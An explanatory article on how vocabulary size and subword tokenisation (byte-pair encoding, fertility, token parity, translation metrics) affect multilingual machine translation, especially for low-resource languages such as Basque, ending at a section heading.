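# Vocabulary size, tokenisation and the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages in multilingual translation

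## How translation models cut text into subwords

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text between human languages. Since the mid-2010s, most systems have been neural networks that learn from large collections of sentences paired with their translations. A multilingual model covers many languages with one network, so developers do not need to build a separate system for each language pair.

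A network of this kind works on numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A tokeniser begins this conversion by cutting the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, characters or bytes (the units in which computers store characters). Every token must come from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which developers choose before training and which is difficult to change afterwards. In a multilingual model, all the languages normally share one vocabulary, so an entry used for an English word is not available for a Basque one. The size of the vocabulary and the way the languages divide it may therefore affect how well the model handles each language and how much computation it needs to do so.

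Basque has no known living relative, and its word endings carry much of what English puts into separate words. In *Investigating the translation capabilities of Large Language Models trained on parallel data*, García Gilabert, Escolano and colleagues (2024) trained three translation models on nine languages, using the same design but vocabularies of 32,000, 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. In all three, the internal representations of Basque lay further from the rest than those of any other language. Tokenisation is one possible cause, but Basque also had less training text than most of the other languages and a different grammar from all of them.

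### From tokens to numbers and back

Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, which is a row in a table of numbers. In the models of García Gilabert and colleagues, each row holds 2,048 numbers. Training adjusts the rows along with the rest of the network, and tokens with similar uses tend to end up with similar rows. To process a sentence, the model looks up the row for each token and passes the rows through its layers, which mix in information from the surrounding tokens.

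Writing runs the other way. After the last layer the model has a vector $h$, a digest of everything read and written so far. It compares $h$ with a learned vector $w_i$ for every entry $i$ in the vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot h}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{w_j \cdot h}}$$

Here $V$ is the number of entries in the vocabulary. The model picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until it produces a token that marks the end. Translation systems often use beam search, which extends several partial translations in parallel and returns the best one. A text with twice as many tokens takes twice as many rounds of calculation. A larger vocabulary adds computation to each round because the sum runs over every entry.

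Imamura and Utiyama (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Multilingual Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation Models*, list five places where a typical translation model uses a vocabulary: the source tokeniser, the target tokeniser, the source embedding table, the target embedding table and the output step. Each could in principle use a different vocabulary, but multilingual models generally use the same one for all five because any of the languages may be the source or the target.

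### Why the pieces are smaller than words

Early neural translation models used whole words as their units, typically with a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000. Languages have far more words than that. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) counted 1.75 million distinct words in a German training text of about 100 million words. A vocabulary containing all of them would still have missed 1,079 words in a separate test text. A word-level model has to replace any word outside its vocabulary with an "unknown" token or look it up in a dictionary.

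Splitting text into single characters solves the coverage problem but makes the text much longer. For the same German text, a vocabulary of only about 3,000 characters left nothing in the test text unknown, but the text grew from 100 million tokens to 550 million. Subwords, which range from one character to a whole word, also left nothing unknown, and a vocabulary of 63,000 of them increased the length to only 112 million tokens.

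There is also a linguistic argument for subwords. Of 100 rare German words that Sennrich and colleagues examined, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A translator can often handle an unfamiliar compound by translating its parts and an unfamiliar name by copying its letters. Their word-level system with a back-off dictionary translated "health research institutes" as *Forschungsinstitute*, which omits "health". A subword system produced *Gesundheits-forsch-ungsinstitu-ten*, which has the right meaning, although the splits make little grammatical sense. For rare words in general, the German output's score rose from 36.8% to 41.8% on a measure that combines how many of the system's words were correct with how many of the correct words it found.

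A subword vocabulary can still lack a character, most often one from a script with thousands of them. Some tokenisers replace the missing character with an unknown token. Others break it into its bytes. Since there are only 256 byte values, a vocabulary that includes them all can represent any text, though the resulting sequence may be long. In an example from Imamura and Utiyama, one missing Japanese character becomes three tokens.

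### Byte-pair encoding, worked by hand

Developers usually choose the subwords with byte-pair encoding (BPE), an old data-compression technique that Sennrich and colleagues adapted to translation. *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (He, Zeng and Jiang, 2025) describes BPE as the most widely adopted tokenisation method in modern large language models. BPE starts with single characters as tokens, counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again. Each join, or merge, adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the procedure stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

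A toy text contains four words: *the* 10 times, *then* 4 times, and the Basque words *etxe* (house) 3 times and *etxean* (in the house) twice. It uses six letters: a, e, h, n, t and x. The pairs t+h and h+e each appear 14 times, once in every *the* and *then*. The pairs inside *etxe* appear 5 times each. This example leaves out the end-of-word markers used in the original method and breaks ties by taking the leftmost pair.

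| Merge | Pair joined | Count | *the* | *then* | *etxe* | *etxean* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | t h e | t h e n | e t x e | e t x e a n |
| 1 | t + h | 14 | th e | th e n | e t x e | e t x e a n |
| 2 | th + e | 14 | the | the n | e t x e | e t x e a n |
| 3 | e + t | 5 | the | the n | et x e | et x e a n |
| 4 | et + x | 5 | the | the n | etx e | etx e a n |
| 5 | etx + e | 5 | the | the n | etxe | etxe a n |

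With room for eight entries (six letters and two merges), the vocabulary contains a whole English word but only single letters for Basque, because Basque's pairs are rarer in this text. Three more merges build *etxe* and reduce *etxean* from six tokens to three. A sixth merge would complete the English word *then*, whose last pair occurs 4 times, and two more would complete *etxean*. BPE therefore builds longer units for the more frequent language first, and for the others as the vocabulary grows. How much larger the vocabulary must be depends on how unbalanced the training text is.

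The tokeniser can also split words that were not in its training text. After five merges, it splits *etxea* (the house), which is absent from the toy text, into *etxe*+*a*. The two languages also share some pieces. The *n* that ends *then* and the *n* that ends *etxean* are one entry with one embedding, although the Basque *n* means "in" and the English *n* means nothing by itself.

In the toy example, *etxe*+*a*+*n* matches Basque grammar (house, the, in) only by luck, because BPE uses only counts. Real tokenisers often cut elsewhere. In *Give your Text Representation Models some Love*, Agerri, San Vicente and colleagues (2020) compared the tokeniser of multilingual BERT, a language model that covers 104 languages, with one they had built for Basque alone. The multilingual tokeniser cut *medikuarenera* (to the doctor) into *medi-kua-rene-ra*, while theirs produced *mediku-aren-era*, which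 matches "doctor", "'s" and "to the". *Etxerantz*, another common word, took four tokens in the first and two in the second. The tokenisers differ in method as well as in training text, so the comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't isolate its cause. Still, the imbalance in the text was large, with about 2.5 billion tokens of English and 35 million of Basque in the Wikipedia data behind multilingual BERT.

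*Subword Regularization* (2018) introduced unigram tokenisation, the main alternative to BPE. The unigram method works in the opposite direction, starting with far more pieces than it needs and giving each a probability. It then repeatedly removes the least useful pieces until the list has the right size, as *Between words and characters* (2021) describes. To cut a sentence, it chooses the split whose piece probabilities have the highest product.

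### Fertility and token parity

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, measures how finely a tokeniser cuts a language. In the toy text after two merges, English has 14 words and 18 tokens (ten of *the* at one token each, four of *then* at two), a fertility of 1.29. Basque has 5 words and 24 tokens, a fertility of 4.8. After five merges, Basque has 9 tokens and a fertility of 1.8. The lowest possible value is 1. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) notes that this means the vocabulary contains every word in the text.

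Fertility is a poor way to compare languages, because languages differ in how much they put into a word. Suppose a tokeniser keeps the English words *in*, *the* and *house* whole and cuts the Basque *etxean* into *etxe*+*a*+*n*. Fertility is 1 for the English and 3 for the Basque, although the two mean the same thing and both take three tokens. Token parity avoids this problem by dividing the number of tokens in one language by the number in a translation of the same text, usually English. Here it is 3/3, or 1. If *etxean* were split into six letters, as it is under the two-merge vocabulary, parity would be 6/3, or 2.

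For a real measurement the texts must be long and the translations careful. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, used 1,997 sentences of English news with professional translations and computed

$$\text{token parity} = \frac{N_{\text{translation}}}{N_{\text{English}}}$$

where each $N$ is the total number of tokens that one tokeniser makes of all the sentences in that version. Basque came out between 1.54 and 1.89 on six current tokenisers, lowest on Mistral's and highest on that of Alibaba's Qwen3. French came out between 1.31 and 1.58. The median over 124 translations into languages and language varieties other than English was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokeniser, so Basque is no outlier on this measure. The outliers are elsewhere: Khmer ranged from 2.43 to 14.32. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between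 Languages*, had earlier found differences of up to 15 times.

A parity above 1 has more than one cause. Serval splits the French figure of 1.31 into two factors. The French translations had 1.18 times as many characters as the English, and Mistral's tokeniser used 1.11 times as many tokens per character for French. Only the second factor depends on the tokeniser, and neglect of a language does not fully explain it. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that tokenisers trained in the same way still compress some languages better than others, largely because of how their design interacts with features of the language.

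Both measures are averages, so two tokenisers can have the same fertility even if one keeps the most common words whole and splits the rest into many pieces while the other splits every word in two. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) points out that fertility also does not distinguish splits that follow the grammar from splits forced by a small vocabulary. In languages written without spaces, such as Chinese, even the number of words in a text is debatable. Fertility and parity both fall as the vocabulary grows, according to *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (2023), but a lower value does not guarantee a better model. Earlier studies cited by He and colleagues found that both measures predict performance on actual tasks poorly. They are best treated as measures of how long the tokenised text is and of the resources that length requires.

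### Translators, directions and resources

Neural translation models come in two main designs. An encoder-decoder has one part that reads the source sentence and another that writes the translation using the first part's output. One example is NLLB, a model for 202 languages that is often used for comparison. A decoder-only model, the design behind most large language models, has a single part that continues a text. It translates by continuing a text that begins with the source sentence. The three PLUME models, trained by García Gilabert and colleagues, are decoder-only. Each prompt contains a source-language tag, the source sentence and a target-language tag.

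PLUME's training text paired Catalan with Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Galician, German, English or Basque. These nine languages make 72 translation directions (nine sources with eight targets each). The 16 directions into or out of Catalan are supervised, meaning the training data included translated sentences for them. The other 56, such as Basque to German, are zero-shot, meaning the training data included both languages but never a sentence in one paired with its translation in the other. Whether a direction is zero-shot depends on the model's training data, so the same directions were not zero-shot for NLLB, which had translated text for them.

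Researchers loosely call languages high-resource or low-resource depending on how much text they have. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) defines a more precise scale, based on the number of sentence pairs with English in OPUS, a public collection of translated text. Languages with more than 100 million pairs count as high-resource, those with 1 to 100 million as medium, those with 100,000 to 1 million as low and those with fewer as very low. French had 289 million, Catalan 5.8 million and Wolof 87,000. The scale doesn't measure the quality of the text or the number of speakers, and many low-resource languages have millions of speakers. Whether Basque seems low-resource depends on the comparison. PLUME's training data held about 2.1 million Basque–Catalan pairs, plus 18 million in which a machine had produced one side, which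 is far more than Wolof had in OPUS but far less than the 172 million pairs for Spanish.

### What translation scores can compare

Human judgement of translations is slow and expensive, so most evidence on vocabularies consists of automatic scores. These scores compare a system's output with a reference translation written by a person.

BLEU, the oldest in common use, counts how many of the output's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in the reference. It combines the four proportions $p_1$ to $p_4$ and multiplies by a penalty $B$ for output that is too short:

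$$\mathrm{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Papers usually report BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100. chrF does something similar with sequences of characters, and measures both how much of the output matches the reference and how much of the reference the output covers. Sennrich and colleagues found that the two scores sometimes disagreed about which system was best. They attributed this to BLEU giving more weight to whether the output matches the reference, and chrF to how much of the reference is covered. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings. It takes in the source, the output and the reference and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1.

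BLEU needs word boundaries, so it also depends on tokenisation. Splitting text into smaller pieces can raise the score with no change in the translation, and Burmese and Khmer do not separate words with spaces. FLORES-101 proposed spBLEU, which splits both output and reference with one subword tokeniser of 256,000 entries, trained on all 101 languages, and then computes BLEU on the pieces. In tests on six languages, spBLEU ranked systems almost exactly as ordinary BLEU did for five (a correlation of 0.99) but much less closely for Tamil (0.41). The procedure is the same for every language, but it still does not treat them equally, because its vocabulary is also shared, and a language that it splits finely gets a score closer to a count of matching characters.

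All four scores work well for comparing systems on one language and one test text. On the FLORES-200 test set, a dedicated bilingual system scored 18.26 BLEU from Catalan into Basque, PLUME with the 32,000-token vocabulary scored 14.38, and the largest NLLB model in the comparison scored 13.13. The three systems ranked in the same order on chrF and COMET. They were all scored against the same reference translations, so any difficulty in scoring Basque applied to all three.

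BLEU scores are hard to compare across languages because BLEU gives no credit for a partly correct word. If a system writes "to the house" instead of "in the house", the English output still matches two of the three words and the sequence "the house". The same mistake in Basque turns *etxean* into *etxera*, which counts as no match even though the first four letters are the same. A wrong ending also breaks every longer sequence that contains the word, including up to four four-word sequences. Basque regularly puts this kind of information into word endings, so its BLEU scores run low for reasons unrelated to how much of the meaning a reader gets.

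PLUME's results show this effect. From Catalan, the 32,000-token model scored 14.38 BLEU into Basque and 24.50 into Spanish. The two languages were almost level in chrF, at 53.29 and 53.37, and close in COMET, at 0.84 and 0.86. chrF has its own bias because it compares characters, and long words with regular endings offer many easy partial matches. COMET's ratings depend on how well its training covered each language, and *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* notes that studies of automatic metrics have included only a handful of low-resource languages. The three scores therefore don't establish how the quality of the Basque output compares with that of the Spanish.

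BLEU scores are misleading even between well-resourced languages. The same model scored 41.92 BLEU into English, far above its score into Spanish, although Spanish is closely related to Catalan. This may be partly because the FLORES sentences were written in English, so the Spanish reference is itself a translation and could have been worded differently. Scores also change with the test text. Into Spanish, every system in the comparison scored between 24 and 26 on FLORES-200 and roughly 10 to 12 points higher, between 35 and 37, on NTREX, a set of news translations.

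It is therefore safer to compare scores for one language on the same test text as the vocabulary changes. Small differences may still be random, since Sennrich and colleagues saw differences of up to 1 BLEU between models on their development set and named controlling for such randomness as an open problem. A gain of one BLEU point may also be worth more or less to a reader in Basque than in Spanish.

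## What a larger vocabulary gains and what it costs

With a larger vocabulary, a tokeniser can keep more words and stems whole, so a sentence takes fewer tokens. But the model then has more entries to learn from the same amount of text, and most of them appear less often. *Optimizing Segmentation Granularity for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes the choice of size as a balance between frequency and length. The best size depends mainly on the amount of translated text. The clearest evidence comes from models of a single language pair, because researchers can change the vocabulary size without also changing how many languages share it.

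### Fewer tokens, but fewer examples of each

Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, so one mistake can lead to more. A larger vocabulary shortens the sequence, which leaves fewer places for a mistake. In *Finding the Optimal Vocabulary Size for Neural Machine Translation*, Gowda and May (2020) weigh this gain against a drawback at the output step. They treat that step as a classifier, which assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, with one class for every token in the vocabulary. Classifiers generally do better when each class has many training examples and no class dominates. A larger vocabulary makes both conditions harder to meet.

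The reason is that word frequencies are very unequal. Under Zipf's law, which holds roughly for natural languages, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the 1,000th most common word occurs about a thousandth as often as the most common one. BPE joins the most frequent pairs first, so each new token tends to be rarer than the ones before it. Each merge also leaves fewer occurrences of the two tokens it joins. In the toy text of the previous section, *the* occurs 14 times as a token after five merges. The sixth merge creates *then*, which uses four of those occurrences, leaving ten.

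Gowda and May measure the imbalance with

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|p_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

where $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p_i$ is token $i$'s share of all the tokens in the text. $D$ is 0 if all tokens are equally common and approaches 1 if a few of them make up almost everything. In the toy text, it rises as the text gets shorter:

| Merges | Vocabulary entries | Tokens in the text | Average uses per entry | $D$ |
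|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 70 | 11.7 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 8 | 42 | 5.3 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 11 | 27 | 2.5 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 14 | 19 | 1.4 | 0.71 |

After eight merges, every word is one token. *Etxean* (in the house) then has only two examples, and since it no longer shares a token with *etxe* (house), the model has to learn from those two that the word is related to houses. After five merges, *etxe* is a token in both words and has five examples. The toy text exaggerates the effect because entries such as *th* drop out of use, whereas in a real text they would still appear in other words.

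A rare token is hard to learn at both the input and the output of the model. Training adjusts its row in the input table only when the token occurs. Its output vector $w_i$ changes more often, because the output step compares all the tokens every time, but nearly always to lower the token's probability, since some other token is correct. In German-to-English models, Gowda and May found that the rarer a token was in training, the less often the model reproduced it when it appeared in the reference translation. The model also wrote common tokens where they did not belong more often than rare ones. BLEU misses part of this problem because it mainly scores the words a system does write.

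Shorter sequences don't guarantee better output either. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which covers a general language model, describes experiments with a variant of BPE whose tokens can span several words. The variant needed about 29% fewer tokens for English text, but the developers could not reproduce any matching improvement in performance at the scale of their experiments.

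### The size of the embedding table

Each token also costs parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An embedding table has as many of them as there are tokens in the vocabulary, times the width of a row. At the width of the PLUME models, 2,048, this gives:

| Vocabulary | Parameters in one embedding table |
|---|---|
| 32,000 | 66 million |
| 128,000 | 262 million |
| 256,000 | 524 million |

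The output step needs a vector for every token as well, so the cost doubles unless the model uses one table for both purposes.

The translation models of He and colleagues grew from 177 million parameters with a 2,000-token vocabulary to 320 million with a 140,000-token vocabulary. That is about 1,040 parameters for each added token, so embeddings must have made up nearly half of the largest model. Experiments that enlarge the vocabulary therefore usually enlarge the model too, and any gain may come partly from the extra parameters. These parameters are unusual, though, because the model uses a token's input embedding only when that token occurs.

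A larger vocabulary can make translation faster or slower, because it splits sentences into fewer tokens but needs a larger table. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Vocabulary Learning via Optimal Transport for Neural Machine Translation*, compared English–German models with vocabularies of 11,600 and 33,600 tokens on the same hardware. The model with the smaller vocabulary split sentences into more tokens but still processed 133 sentences per second, compared with 101 for the other. They attribute this mainly to the memory freed by the smaller table, which allowed larger batches of sentences. The output calculation hardly became faster, because GPUs do its sums in parallel.

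### How the best size depends on the data

For some years researchers mostly copied their vocabulary size from earlier work. Ding, Renduchintala and Duh (2019), in *A Call for Prudent Choice of Subword Merge Operations*, reviewed the 2017 and 2018 papers from the main machine translation conference and found that 30,000 to 40,000 merges was the most common range. None of the papers used fewer than 6,000.

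That default works poorly on small data sets. In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) trained German-to-English models on transcripts of TED talks, reducing the data in steps from 159,000 sentence pairs to 5,000 (about 100,000 English words). They kept a subword only if it occurred at least ten times in the training text and split rarer ones further, because they doubted that a model could learn good embeddings for units it had rarely seen. On the smallest set, this cut the vocabulary from 14,000 tokens to 2,000 and raised BLEU from 7.2 to 12.1, far more than the variation between their three training runs. No other single adjustment for small data helped as much. The translations were still poor, and even with every adjustment the system scored 16.6, about half its score on the full data.

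Ding and colleagues varied the number of merges more systematically, from none (single characters) to 32,000, for translation between English and Arabic, Czech, French and German. They used small data sets and several kinds of network. With a six-layer Transformer, the design most translation models now use, the best results came at 1,000 merges or fewer in all eight directions. The losses were mostly small up to 4,000 merges and became serious beyond 8,000. The Arabic-to-English score fell from 30.8 BLEU at 500 merges to 27.5 at 32,000. The best and worst settings differed by 2.4 to 4.0 points, depending on the direction. When they retrained the Arabic systems from three more random starting points, the order of the settings largely held. They advise searching between 0 and 4,000 merges for low-resource pairs.

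Ding and colleagues acknowledge limits to this advice. With LSTMs, an older kind of network, they found no typical best number of merges. With 2.61 million Russian–English sentence pairs, the trend reversed, and Russian-to-English translation scored 30.4 at 500 merges and 31.0 at 16,000. They warn against applying the low-resource result to language pairs with this much data.

Going from 500 to 32,000 merges lowered BLEU by 1.6 points from Portuguese into English but by 4.0 from Hungarian. In a regression over ten language pairs, a large vocabulary appeared to do more harm when the source language was agglutinative, meaning that it builds words by stringing endings together, as Hungarian, Turkish and Basque do. This fits the *etxean* example, where a large vocabulary turns each combination of stem and endings into a separate rare token. But ten pairs are few for a regression with nine linguistic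 features, and Basque was not among the languages.

Gowda and May explained why the best vocabulary size varies. They trained Transformers on between 30,000 and 4.5 million sentence pairs, for German–English in both directions and from English into Hindi and Lithuanian, with vocabularies from single characters up to 64,000 tokens. As the vocabulary grew, BLEU rose to a peak and then fell. The peak was at 8,000 tokens or fewer for every data set except the largest, where German to English did best at 64,000. The peak was as low as 500 tokens for English to Hindi with half a million pairs. Single characters were never the best choice, although they had been for Czech in experiments by Ding and colleagues.

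Gowda and May drew a rule from these curves, which is to use the largest vocabulary in which at least 95% of the tokens have 100 or more examples in the training text. The rule adjusts to the amount of data, because more tokens reach 100 examples in a larger text. It ignores the rarest 5% of tokens as noise. They derived the rule from the same experiments it explains, so those experiments don't test it independently. The position of the peak also varied a good deal between data sets of similar size.

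Training on other text first can also favour a larger vocabulary. He and colleagues trained each of their models on a large collection for one language pair before the final training on a small one. For German and English, the small collection came from the same TED competition that Sennrich and Zhang used, but here small vocabularies did badly. German to English scored 21.5 BLEU with 8,000 tokens and 30.0 with 80,000, then levelled off. Chinese to English kept improving up to 130,000. The most likely reason is that the large collection had already supplied enough examples of the rarer tokens, though the extra parameters may have helped. Developers of general language models train on far more text and use even larger vocabularies. The Trinity developers chose 200,000 tokens after comparing several sizes.

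### Larger units for reading, smaller units for writing

A translation model for one language pair can split one language into smaller units than the other. *BERT, mBERT, or BiBERT?* (2021) reports a test that kept the source vocabulary fixed and varied the target vocabulary between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, using about 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. The 8,000-token vocabulary gave the highest BLEU, although with one of the encoders the size made almost no difference when translating from German into English.

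The fullest study of the question is *Segmentation Beyond Defaults* by Yadav and Shrivastava (2025), who call the use of different merge counts for the two languages asymmetric BPE. For English and Hindi, they combined eight merge counts on the source side, from 500 to 32,000, with the same eight on the target side. They trained all 64 combinations in both directions on six amounts of data, for a total of 768 systems. They scored the output with chrF++, which extends chrF by counting matching words and word pairs. The table compares the best system with equal merge counts and the best with unequal ones.

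| Direction | Sentence pairs | Best equal merges | chrF++ | Best unequal merges (source / target) | chrF++ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi to English | 50,000 | 4,000 | 23.49 | 16,000 / 500 | 29.33 | +5.84 |
| | 100,000 | 500 | 39.28 | 8,000 / 500 | 40.75 | +1.47 |
| | 500,000 | 4,000 | 52.45 | 4,000 / 500 | 53.37 | +0.92 |
| | 1 million | 8,000 | 55.04 | 16,000 / 4,000 | 55.39 | +0.35 |
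| | 4 million | 32,000 | 57.83 | 25,000 / 16,000 | 58.18 | +0.35 |
| | 8 million | 32,000 | 58.71 | 4,000 / 32,000 | 58.75 | +0.04 |
| English to Hindi | 50,000 | 8,000 | 18.39 | 8,000 / 500 | 23.83 | +5.44 |
| | 100,000 | 4,000 | 29.04 | 8,000 / 500 | 35.00 | +5.96 |
| | 500,000 | 4,000 | 47.07 | 4,000 / 500 | 47.55 | +0.48 |
| | 1 million | 8,000 | 49.16 | 8,000 / 2,000 | 49.75 | +0.59 |
| | 4 million | 16,000 | 51.76 | 32,000 / 25,000 | 52.00 | +0.24 |
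| | 8 million | 25,000 | 52.63 | 16,000 / 25,000 | 53.00 | +0.37 |

With up to half a million pairs, the best system always had 500 merges on the target side and between 4,000 and 16,000 on the source side. The reverse arrangement did much worse. With 100,000 pairs, the Hindi-to-English score fell to 23.36 when the source had 500 merges and the target 25,000, almost 16 points below the best system with equal merges on both sides.

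One sentence from a test on texts about artificial intelligence illustrates the scores. The English meant that machine translation systems on social media let a reader translate users' posts with a single click. After training on 100,000 pairs, the system with 32,000 merges on both sides produced Hindi meaning that social media sites are used in English. With 4,000 merges on both sides, the Hindi read better but left out "commonly" and "click". With 8,000 on one side and 500 on the other, the translation kept nearly the whole meaning but mistranslated "posts" as "jobs".

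Smaller units probably help more on the target side because the model has to generate the target text but only read the source. A rare source word has a poorly trained embedding, but the neighbouring words still help the model to interpret it. To produce a rare target word, the model has to select exactly the right token from the whole vocabulary, and Gowda and May's results suggest that it will seldom select a rare one. If the tokeniser splits the word into common pieces, the model has had many training examples of each piece, though the output is longer and has more places to go wrong. The model doesn't have to choose the source tokens, so larger units shorten the input at less risk. Yadav and Shrivastava add that a smaller target vocabulary makes it easier to learn which parts of the two sentences correspond. The experiments show the pattern but don't distinguish between these explanations.

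The comparison also somewhat favours unequal merges, because it sets the best of 56 unequal systems against the best of only 8 equal ones, and the best of a larger group tends to score higher by chance. Two further English-to-Hindi tests, on texts about artificial intelligence and chemistry, help to judge how much this matters because they reuse the systems chosen on the main test. With 100,000 training pairs, the advantage remained large, at 8.3 points on artificial intelligence and 6.4 on chemistry. With a million pairs, the system that had won the main test by 0.59 points lost on both. The large gains on small data are therefore real, but differences of a few tenths of a point on large data may be due to chance.

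Yadav and Shrivastava then tested two unequal settings, 8,000 / 500 and 16,000 / 500, on 100,000 sentence pairs between English and each of Telugu, Shona, Norwegian, Kyrgyz, Hausa and Inuktitut. Asymmetric BPE did significantly better in 10 of the 12 directions, including all six from English. But they compared it only with equal settings of 4,000 and 32,000 merges. They left out 500 on both sides, which had been the best equal setting for Hindi to English with the same amount of data and had come within 1.5 points of the best unequal one. Some of the gain in the six new pairs may therefore come from a small target vocabulary, regardless of the size of the source vocabulary.

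### Choosing the size automatically

Finding the best size by experiment means training a full system for every candidate, so researchers have looked for ways to calculate it from the text beforehand. Xu and colleagues proposed the best-known method, VOLT. It starts from entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode a token when one knows only how common each token is, and divides it by the average token length $L$:

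$$H = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ and $K$ mean the same as in the formula for $D$. A larger vocabulary usually lowers $H$, and VOLT searches for the size at which each added token lowers it most. In the toy text, $H$ is 2.23 bits with no merges, 1.72 with two, 0.94 with five and 0.69 with eight. It falls by 0.25 bits per added token, then 0.26, then 0.08, so among these sizes VOLT would choose five merges, which leaves *etxe* whole and *etxean* still in three pieces. To find good vocabularies quickly, VOLT treats the task as moving characters into candidate tokens at the lowest cost, a standard mathematical problem called optimal transport.

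On 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, VOLT selected a vocabulary of 11,600 tokens and reached 29.8 BLEU, compared with 29.3 for the usual 30,000 BPE merges and 29.9 for the best result in a full search over twelve sizes. The search took 384 GPU hours, while VOLT took about 30, nearly all of them to train the final system. Ordinary BPE with a vocabulary of about the same size performed similarly, so nearly all the benefit came from the size rather than from which tokens VOLT selected. The measure VOLT uses to choose a vocabulary predicts BLEU only moderately well. Xu and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated on two-thirds of 45 language pairs, with a median correlation of 0.4.

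Later tests of VOLT have had mixed results. Yadav and Shrivastava's best unequal settings beat it at every data size, but these were chosen from 64 settings, compared with one for VOLT. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Vocabularizing Training for Neural Machine Translation*, object to choosing a vocabulary by any calculation made before training. They found that trained models use only part of their BPE vocabulary, and that retraining with a vocabulary derived from the model's own output improved scores by up to 1.49 BLEU.

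Another criterion is description length, which accepts a merge only if it shortens the encoded text by more than the space needed to list the new token. Liyanage and Yvon (2026), in *Rethinking BPE*, used this and several similar criteria to trim the tokeniser of an existing language model. From Sinhala into English, the full tokeniser gave 23.2 BLEU. A version of description length kept about 5,500 merges and gave 22.2, while VOLT's measure kept 5,900 and gave 23.7. Both trimmed versions also used machine-written extra text and a second pass that replaced weak merges. The model was already trained, so these results show how many merges it could do without, but not which vocabulary size would have been best to train with.

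He et al. suggest enlarging the vocabulary until token frequencies closely follow Zipf's law. They measure the fit by how nearly a plot of frequency against rank on logarithmic scales forms a straight line. In their German and French experiments, fit and BLEU rose together and levelled off at similar vocabulary sizes, but both tend to rise as the vocabulary grows, so the correlation doesn't show that one explains the other. For Chinese to English, the fit got worse between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens while BLEU almost doubled, from 8.3 to 16.2.

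Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, raise a more general problem for criteria based on compression. An untrained model that gives all $V$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability needs $N \log V$ bits to encode a text of $N$ tokens. As the vocabulary grows, $N$ falls and $\log V$ rises, so the product can have a minimum even though the model has learned nothing. On web text, the minimum came at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens for English, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. Chinese had no minimum up to about a million. The paper studied general language models, not translation models, but the arithmetic is the same for any text. A method that looks for the shortest encoding could therefore pick a vocabulary size because of this arithmetic alone.

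Training trial models therefore remains the most reliable way to choose a vocabulary size, and the results mostly agree for Transformers trained from scratch on one language pair. With up to about a million sentence pairs, the best target vocabulary is small, usually 8,000 tokens or fewer and sometimes only a few hundred merges, and a poor choice can lower the score by several points. With several million sentence pairs, larger vocabularies do as well or better, and the choice matters less. In Yadav and Shrivastava's largest experiments, the best and worst of 64 settings were about 2.5 points apart. All these figures are for vocabularies used entirely for one language pair.

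## How languages come to hold unequal shares of a shared vocabulary

Hundreds of languages may share one vocabulary in a multilingual model, and developers rarely decide directly how many entries each language gets. The split depends on the text they use to train the tokeniser, which can have a different mix of languages from the text they later use to train the model.

### One count for all the languages

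BPE keeps a single count for each pair of tokens, whatever language the pair occurs in. If language $i$ makes up a share $\alpha_i$ of the text, and pair $p$ makes up a proportion $r_i(p)$ of all the pairs in that language, then its proportion in the whole text is roughly

$$C(p) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, r_i(p)$$

Each merge joins the pair with the highest $C$. Suppose that 99% of the text is English and 1% is Basque. A pair that occurs only in Basque and makes up one in 1,000 Basque pairs makes up one in 100,000 pairs overall. An English pair is equally common overall if it makes up one in 99,000 English pairs. BPE therefore adds entries for rare English words before it has built common Basque ones.

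Researchers can even estimate the mixture from the order of the merges. The pair joined at each step must have had the highest total at that point, which rules out some values of the shares $\alpha_i$. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined thousands of these constraints to estimate what text developers had used for well-known tokenisers. They estimated that the text was about 99% English for GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, and that 39% was in other languages for GPT-4o, released in 2024.

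Counts are added up across languages, so a pair of Latin letters can be counted in dozens of languages, while a pair of Thai letters is counted only in Thai. Languages in widely used scripts therefore get some vocabulary entries even with little text of their own, though these entries may not suit them. Chung, Garrette and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Multilingual Models with Language-Clustered Vocabularies*, give the example of *la*, a useful piece in French and Spanish. A vocabulary trained on 104 languages together split the common Swahili adverb *lazima* into *la* and *zima*, a division unrelated to Swahili grammar.

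### Scripts that start further behind

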